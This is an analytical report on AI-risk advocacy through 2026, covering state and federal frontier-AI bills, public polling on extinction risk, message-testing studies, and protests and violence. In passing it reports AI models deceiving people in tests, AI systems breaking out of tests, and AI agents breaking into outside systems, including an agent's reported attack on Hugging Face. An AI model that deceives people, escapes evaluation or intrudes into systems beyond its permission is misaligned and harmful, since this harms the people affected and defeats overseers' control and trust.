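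Pressure against state AI laws worked without a court ruling. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems with one based on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law on frontier models. It died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

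Other states ignored the pressure. Connecticut's governor, for example, signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also describes the group's main argument, which is that preempting state AI laws would, by its estimate, save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions.

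In his order, Trump told his advisers to exempt child-safety laws from any preemption they proposed to Congress, but he did not exempt laws about catastrophic risk. This suggests that the White House feared the coalition's child-safety advocates more than its AI-risk groups.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks covering risks such as a model evading oversight. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million a day. A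 federal centre would also have licensed outside auditors.

Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, which can attack computer systems, had motivated her to get involved. That announcement was not part of a campaign, but Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53. In Kingdon's terms, the announcement opened a policy window, and small groups had already helped write a usable text.

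The same groups then fought the draft because of its preemption clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. His group had started advertising against a ban on state AI laws in Trahan's home state before she published the draft. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed the clause.

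It was unclear how much the clause would have blocked. Some commentators thought it would remove only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought such a swap reasonable but doubted that a court would read the clause that narrowly. His doubt has some support, since Roll Call reports that Trahan's own office expected the clause to override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-made content, neither of which is about catastrophes.

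Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill limits preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would not preempt general laws, laws protecting minors or rules for those who use AI.

The federal powers in the bill also grew. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed on a fresh finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while this bill would let the government order a shutdown. The standard for auditors is looser than many campaigners would like, because mitigation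 counts as acceptable once a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

On 19 November Trahan proposed a further change, "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would stand. Carson had asked for almost exactly that in June. The groups can claim some credit for the narrowing in July, which followed weeks of their criticism, though child-safety advocates had also objected. The November change is harder to credit to them, because Democrats had won the House sixteen days earlier and no longer needed to concede as much.

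### Two readings of SB 1047

Supporters can argue that the defeat of SB 1047 helped their cause. The veto led to the academics' report, the report to SB 53, and SB 53 to the laws in New York and Illinois and then to a federal bill. Each step is well documented, and the same senator and two of the same sponsors were behind both SB 1047 and SB 53. A modest bill in 2024 might have produced a law like SB 53 a year sooner, but Newsom would have had less reason to commission the report or to show that he was not against all regulation.

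Alternatively, SB 1047 may have frightened the industry into demanding federal preemption, in which case the campaign put every state AI law at risk. The timing fits this reading, since OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024 partly by arguing that the federal government should set such rules, and the moratorium reached the House less than a year later. The fight also gave companies a reason to organise politically.

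But fear of SB 1047 was probably not the main cause of the push for preemption, because the first preemption clause covered nearly every kind of AI and automated decision, not just frontier models. The trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. SB 53 was one of the few that dealt with catastrophic risk. Trump's order singled out Colorado's discrimination law, which the state's governor had signed before SB 1047 reached a final vote. Companies that sell nationwide would have wanted one set of rules anyway, as they have long wanted for data privacy.

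A count of bills understates the importance of SB 1047, which threatened the largest developers with the largest penalties. The bill probably made a few powerful firms want preemption sooner and more strongly. That is backlash, but the evidence so far does not show that the campaign backfired. Every attempt at preemption in Congress has failed, and the frontier laws are still in force or due to take effect. Colorado has had the heaviest loss, on an issue that most AI-risk groups did not campaign on. This judgement would change if a federal law overrode the state laws and then went unenforced.

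### Bills to ban superintelligence

The demand for a ban reached two legislatures in the same month. The campaigners' role is clearer in Britain, where Alex Sobel, already an ally of ControlAI, introduced the bill.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published their bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before any public release. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban also covers systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Current models sometimes deceive people in tests, so the ban, read strictly, might cover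 systems already on sale, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

MIRI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had spent a year or more popularising this demand, and nobody else had promoted it as hard. The sponsors gave other reasons too. Sanders told reporters that company leaders had admitted to losing control, and he also worried about democracy and the financial system. *TIME*'s *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) had covered both bills by 8 September, so Jacob Coxon's resignation that month is unlikely to have started either. The campaigns probably supplied the idea, and AI systems breaking out of tests gave legislators a reason to adopt it.

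Even some allies had reservations. The Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until safeguards passed. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

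The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". The campaigns can claim only a small part of the credit for the accord, because it isn't binding and it followed weeks of disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems.

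Democrats will hold both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, including the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar ban. At the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. Any bill the new Congress passes will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

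The table rates how closely each outcome is tied to the work of AI-risk groups.

| Outcome | Link to the campaigns | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Moderate; governments had begun before the open letters | Binding, with fines since August 2026 |
| Bletchley summit and UK institute | Moderate; strongest on the choice of subject | None on companies |
| SB 1047 (California) | Strong; two groups sponsored it | None; vetoed |
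| SB 53 (California) | Strong; the veto of SB 1047 led to it | Binding; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Fairly strong; Encode worked on it | Binding from January 2027; up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois frontier law | Fairly strong; Encode worked on it | Binding; adds outside audits |
| Senate vote against the moratorium | Weak; a much larger coalition opposed it | Left states free to regulate |
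| Executive Order 14365 | Weak, as an unwanted effect | Binds federal agencies; cannot repeal state laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Moderate; its model was SB 53, but Mythos prompted it | None yet |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Moderate; groups popularised the demand | None yet |
| Sobel's bill (UK) | Strong; he had worked with ControlAI | None; no government support |
| September 2026 White House accord | Weak; incidents came first | Voluntary |

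## Have extinction warnings changed what the public thinks?

Most Americans were uneasy about AI well before September 2026, and most already wanted rules for it. Extinction warnings probably added to the unease, but so did job fears and a series of incidents involving AI systems. Even so, few voters treated AI as a leading issue, and an employee's resignation did more to change that than any other event.

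Polls on AI measure people's beliefs (such as whether AI could cause extinction), their support for rules, and salience, which is how high the issue ranks among their concerns. People often confuse these three, but a campaign can raise any one of them without changing the others.

### How many people think AI could end humanity?

In recent US polls the answer runs from about a quarter to nearly three quarters, depending on the question.

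- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.
- YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned that one would end the human race.
- In a Politico poll from mid-September 2026, 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.
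- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That includes 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned.

People can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely, so Quinnipiac's figure includes many who would not have said yes to Jain's question. Headlines blur the difference further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported Politico's "moderate risk" as fear.

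People also readily agree that humanity might go extinct. In an earlier YouGov survey about nine possible causes of extinction, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said so of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. More people also worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

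A pollster has to ask the same question at least twice to show that opinion has changed. Our World in Data, a research site, says that long-run, comparable data on AI are rare. Most surveys are run only once, and the two recurring ones the site follows ask about job automation and robots outthinking people, not extinction.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows one of the few real trends. The share of liberals who worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the warnings caused this change, they increased worry among liberals but not conservatives.

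Awareness has grown too. The Existential Risk Observatory, which exists partly to make such risks better known, has surveyed the public since December 2022. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* suggests that awareness is rising faster than in the previous two years, though the group acknowledges that it has few data points.

### Did concern about losing control fall by half?

One critic of extinction messages argues that they are already failing. As evidence, he says the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

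Seismic's survey could not have shown this fall alone, because it was run only once, in June 2025. It questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). The 67% must therefore come from an earlier poll, which may have covered different countries or asked a different question. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release that announced the results, does not list the fall among its key findings.

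Seismic's own staff have since described the trend differently. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%, citing the Seismic survey as part of their evidence. They had no motive to hide a fall, since it would have supported their view that extinction messages don't work.

The two figures probably come from different questions. Wording alone can easily produce a gap of 31 points, as the range from 27% to 73% in the American polls shows. YouGov asked the same question repeatedly over this period and slightly beyond it, and found no fall in concern among liberals and almost none among conservatives. The claim that concern halved should not be used as evidence until somebody produces two polls that asked the same question.

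### Support for rules

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly the same share said so about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

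These opinions were not new. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. Pew let people answer that they were not sure, and excluding the 16% who did would raise its figure to 75%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May.

Support for halting AI development shrinks when people can choose something milder. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants a prohibition on superintelligence, polled 2,000 adults and found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A year later Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.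 Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down. Transparency and testing laws like those Encode promotes are therefore much closer to majority opinion than a ban is.

Many people have no settled view. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 41% of Americans expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far, which leaves about a third unsure.

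Campaigners may not need to convince anyone about extinction to get this support. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' concern about AI may be widening. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%. Part of that change may come from comparing two pollsters. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide in a poll on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

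### Why salience matters more to politicians

Kuperman argued that Congress acts reliably only when its members fear losing their seats. A member who votes against a popular rule loses support only from people who notice and care enough to vote differently because of it. If most of those who want the rule are thinking about prices or immigration when they vote, a member who opposes it loses almost no support, and a company's donations or threats can easily outweigh that loss.

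In Jain's poll from early summer 2026, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but still left AI off that list.

Think extinction likely and rank AI in their top two: 27% − 25% = 2%

Rank AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely: 6% − 2% = 4%

So about two thirds of the people who cared most about AI had some reason other than extinction. Among voters who expected extinction, about one in thirteen treated AI as a priority.

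Political scientists have evidence that majority support is not enough to change policy. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of nearly 1,800 US policy questions with the preferences of average citizens, rich citizens and interest groups. After accounting for the preferences of rich citizens and interest groups, they found that those of average citizens had almost no separate effect on policy. Critics replied that average and rich Americans usually agree, so average citizens often get their way regardless. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude more narrowly from this kind of research that officials and organised interests decide an issue while the public ignores it, and lose some of that freedom once it becomes prominent.

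Measures of how much people worry about AI depend on wording as much as the other figures do. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration. But asking about the next five years encourages people to think about a fast-growing technology, and voters choosing a candidate next month may have other concerns.

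American voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to support on the issue. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a Twitter thread that warned about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views by 25 September, though one person can account for many views. Weeks of news coverage and a wave of attacks on AI-risk groups followed. The attacks may have kept the subject in the news.

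Johnston, who sympathises with the groups, also cites Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, which found that AI's salience rose more in a week than in the past year. No campaign has a comparable result. But the finding only compares two increases and doesn't include the share of people who rank AI as a top issue. If that share had risen by one point over the year, a two-point rise in the week would fit the finding.

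Opinions of AI seem to have changed less than the amount of attention people paid to it. In a Quinnipiac poll at the end of September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was also close to Pew's figure from February. But YouGov described concern as rising quickly that month.

Coxon was a departing employee, so no AI-risk group can clearly take credit for his effect on the public. The groups may have helped journalists and legislators understand what he said, but the polls cannot show whether they did. He may have been more believable than other messengers because a person who gives up a job to issue a warning is harder to accuse of advertising. Engagious had tried to persuade people by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, and found that the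 quotes were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

Other events in the same period may also have affected public opinion. OpenAI had disclosed its agent's attack on Hugging Face in July, and company heads called for slower development soon after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

Job fears had been growing for longer. In April 2025, 56% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, and by March 2026 it was 70%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). The share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. In June 2026, 52% of adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, as TechSpot (2026) reported. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a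 truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry was self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. AI-risk groups are unlikely to have caused that worry.

### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Some researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and other existing harms from AI have accused AI-risk groups of drawing attention away from these harms. They reason that people can only worry about so much, so every story about a future catastrophe leaves less concern for someone a faulty algorithm has just rejected for a job. If they were right, the campaigns would do harm even if they provoked no opposition.

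The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in three experiments, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its immediate harms, and others described its benefits. The participants then said how worried they were about various dangers.

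Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms whatever they had read. This is good evidence that such headlines don't distract individual readers from immediate harms, because the random assignment rules out other explanations and the sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects.

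The experiments do not settle whether extinction warnings distract institutions from problems such as discrimination. Newspapers have limited front-page space, legislatures have limited time for debate, and funders cannot spend the same money on both issues. The experiments also measured people's answers soon after they read a few headlines, which is very different from three years of news coverage.

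### Which messages make people want to act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about extinction with messages on other subjects. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst among most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

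This method ranks messages against each other without a control group, so it cannot show whether a message changed anyone's mind. A message can rank last and still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say about a theme. One badly received message, about an AI therapist, lowered the overall mental health score, and a better extinction message might have raised the extinction score.

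A trial by the Social Change Lab, a British research group, comes closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act on them. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation.

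Extinction came last in both tests, but their results on jobs differed. This may be because a message about jobs can be compelling without leading to political action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw a political solution, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The British trial had no separate message about children, so the evidence that child safety moves people comes mainly from the American ranking and from how people reacted to events. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

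They offer three psychological explanations for why extinction warnings did poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not examine them. Both tests also took place before September 2026, when AI agents were not yet regularly in the news, so extinction warnings might score better now.

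### Should campaigners talk about extinction first?

Some people who fear extinction want campaigners to start with other issues. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, calls extinction his main concern but says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to join parents worried about their children and neighbours fighting data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will regulate AI one way or another, and that whoever brings organised voters will shape the result. Local causes can gather people faster. PauseAI's largest protest drew 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, although signing takes less effort than marching.

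The commentator Anton Leicht objects that such a movement would end up dropping the issue of extinction. People rally for child-safety laws and local bans on data centres, and winning those might do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. He also thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could damage both.

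The fight over preemption partly supports both McCoy and Leicht. Child-safety advocates did much to defeat the 2025 moratorium, as McCoy would expect, but Trump's later order offered an exemption to child-safety laws and not to laws on catastrophic risk. Politicians can satisfy child-safety advocates, the larger group, and give nothing to the smaller group concerned with catastrophic risk, as Leicht fears.

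The message tests also leave out legislators, the audience that matters most to inside lobbying. Many of the British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement had a whole meeting to hear the argument and ask questions, whereas someone scrolling past an advertisement has a few seconds. Sherman himself joined the cause after reading a magazine article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone on Earth would die, so the message does recruit some committed people even if most readers are unmoved.

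A group could talk to voters about jobs and children and to legislators about extinction. This would fit the evidence on what each audience responds to, but the group would need to be open about it. Voters may feel used if they learn that a campaign about their children was mainly about extinction, and opponents would have an incentive to tell them.

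## Do protests and radical demands help or hurt moderate groups?

AI protests have probably been too small so far to help or hurt moderate groups much. Studies of other movements suggest that disruptive protesters lose public sympathy but can make moderate groups look better by comparison. The benefit seems to depend on the public seeing the two as separate, which may be difficult when AI-risk groups have similar names and the same donors.

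### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht set out his full argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, two weeks before MIRI's leaders published their book. He argues that people join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and judge it by whether it wins those demands. Changing a demand can feel like betrayal and split the members. But useful demands on AI keep changing because the technology does. Activists who had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Transparency laws are a more realistic demand but too dull to draw large crowds to a protest.

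The leaders of an AI movement would find it hard to justify a new demand to their members, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because changes in the number of deaths are visible to everyone.

He also expects other causes to take over the movement quickly, especially before a populist presidential election in 2028, because organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or big technology companies.

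Organised support could also discredit genuine support. A senator cares little about the votes of 5,000 activists but may take their views as a sign of what many other voters think, unless the senator learns that a donor paid to recruit them. Leicht thinks the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium because its members believed the opposition was real. He says Trump administration officials were already watching where safety donors' money went and readily dismissed advice they could link to that money.

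His last worry is that expert groups would take the blame for protesters' excesses. Most people know little about AI safety, so what they see on the news will shape their view of the whole field. Opponents would look for links between the protesters and the experts and find common donors. The field had already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor convicted of fraud.

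Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. If a protest went wrong, such a group would suffer less because the public doesn't think of it as part of AI safety. He also wants donors to cut all ties with movement-building. But Encode shares a donor with MIRI, so an opponent could accuse it of being manufactured too.

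### What the movement-builders reply

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence. He wants AI-risk groups to ally with people who have power of their own, such as workers and voters. He isn't worried about other causes taking over, because he blames both job losses and surveillance on unaccountable billionaires and executives.

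Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. He also wants it to appeal to both parties, because he has seen climate change become a partisan issue in the United States.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts underestimate how well the public can understand a complicated subject. She thinks the climate movement benefits from having many kinds of groups and tactics because the groups all want to limit warming, but she is unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a comparable goal. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined work in Parliament with public pressure. But Parliament took twenty years to ban the slave trade after campaigners formed their committee in 1787, which would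 be far too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI risk, complains that the field rarely tries anything without firm proof that it will work. Nobody can offer such proof for a kind of movement that doesn't exist yet. Leicht admitted to Transformer that he has no solution to the huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

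### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's more extreme groups on support for its moderate ones. It could raise that support, because a group that holds meetings may look reasonable next to one that breaks windows, or lower it, because the public may decide that the two are much the same.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on this question, with 2,772 participants. Everyone read about one campaign group, then about a second, moderate group whose description was always the same. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical aims and, separately, whether it used radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The radical tactics were damaging fuel companies' property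 and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

The moderate group had more support when the other group used radical tactics (an average of 73.2 out of 100) than when it used peaceful ones (69.3), and participants were more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. Support also rose slightly in an experiment about animal rights, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

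Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This result is more relevant to AI because PauseAI and ControlAI have ambitious demands but use lawful methods. Campaigners sometimes argue that demanding a ban makes an audit law look moderate, but these experiments did not support this. Legislators may react differently from the public because they bargain over bills, and California passed SB 53 after a stronger bill had failed. Radical aims hurt the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the radical group was 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical, a larger drop than radical tactics caused.

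Participants read about both groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast stronger than it would be in real life. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents convince the public that the two are the same group.

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The more people's awareness of Just Stop Oil grew, the more they tended to warm to Friends of the Earth.

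A UN climate summit took place at the same time and may explain part of the rise. People who follow climate news closely may also have noticed the protests and warmed to Friends of the Earth for separate reasons. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies.

### Winning attention and losing sympathy

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which shares two authors with the 2022 experiments, reports six experiments on protests such as blocking roads and vandalising property. People supported a movement less when they read that it used these tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less. They thought the tactics immoral and identified less with the protesters. The dilemma is that these tactics can also win attention and put pressure on institutions.

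Support fell even among people who shared the protesters' politics. Conservatives' support fell when anti-abortion activists blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals' support fell when protesters held up Trump supporters on their way to a rally. Activists may not expect this. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a small survey of 121 activists, all but seven of whom were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics and believed such tactics would increase popular support.

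Both sets of experiments found that radical groups lose support, but they differ on whether the cause does too. In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics did not reduce support for climate policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British people. But *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports a much larger experiment, on 8,001 French citizens, in which the more extreme the protest people read about, the less they supported both the activists and the policies. A moderate climate group did not benefit. So the radical flank effect is possible but far from dependable.

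Just Stop Oil's three years of protests provide evidence from outside experiments. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but that most of it was hostile. In their July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only about 7% could say roughly what it wanted, which was an end to new oil and gas licences.

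The protests may still have put licences on the agenda. British newspapers ran 106 articles mentioning licences in March 2023 and 1,304 that August. Ministers also used Just Stop Oil against its allies, and the energy secretary called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Support for a ban on new licences fell that summer, mainly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues think government messages caused the dip, not the protests, and they found almost no change in concern about the climate. Politicians did cite the group to justify tougher laws on protest.

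### What PauseAI and Stop AI have done

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, uses civil disobedience and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Other organisers have since held protests, some about different harms.

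- September 2025: Michaël Trazzi spends a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, partly because a short PauseAI protest had seemed too easy to ignore.
- March 2026: Trazzi's Stop the AI Race rallies outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Transformer puts the turnout between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.
- August 2026: 13 students occupy OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.
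- August 2026: Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI protester, faces 14 days in jail. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) calls her the first person jailed for such a protest.
- 20 October 2026: campaigners hold a national walkout in the United States. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers one of the rallies.
- 21 November 2026: about 1,000 people march to Downing Street to demand a pause, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.
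- 5 December 2026: hundreds march through London with Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull The Plug, which campaigns against technology companies' control of AI.

Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, attributes the November march to PauseAI. The march drew more than three times the group's previous record of 300 people. That is fast growth, but the crowd was still small for central London.

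Some coverage has misrepresented what the protesters want. AI-generated coverage of the March rally showed a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs. The real signs were more obscure, including one with a wish that the companies' chips would shatter.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who, according to Transformer, was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

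On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord forum over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The messages do not show that anyone on the forum encouraged him.

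The attack raises a harder problem for AI-risk groups than for most campaigns, because a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that violence against it is justified. Transformer argues that decades of similarly grave warnings about the climate have produced less violence than this reasoning would suggest, and that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. Both points are plausible, though neither rules out another attack by one person. Many social media users with no apparent connection to AI safety cheered the attack, so hostility to AI executives extends beyond people worried about extinction.

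The Center for AI Safety had already faced a smaller version of the problem. It parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips emerged of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

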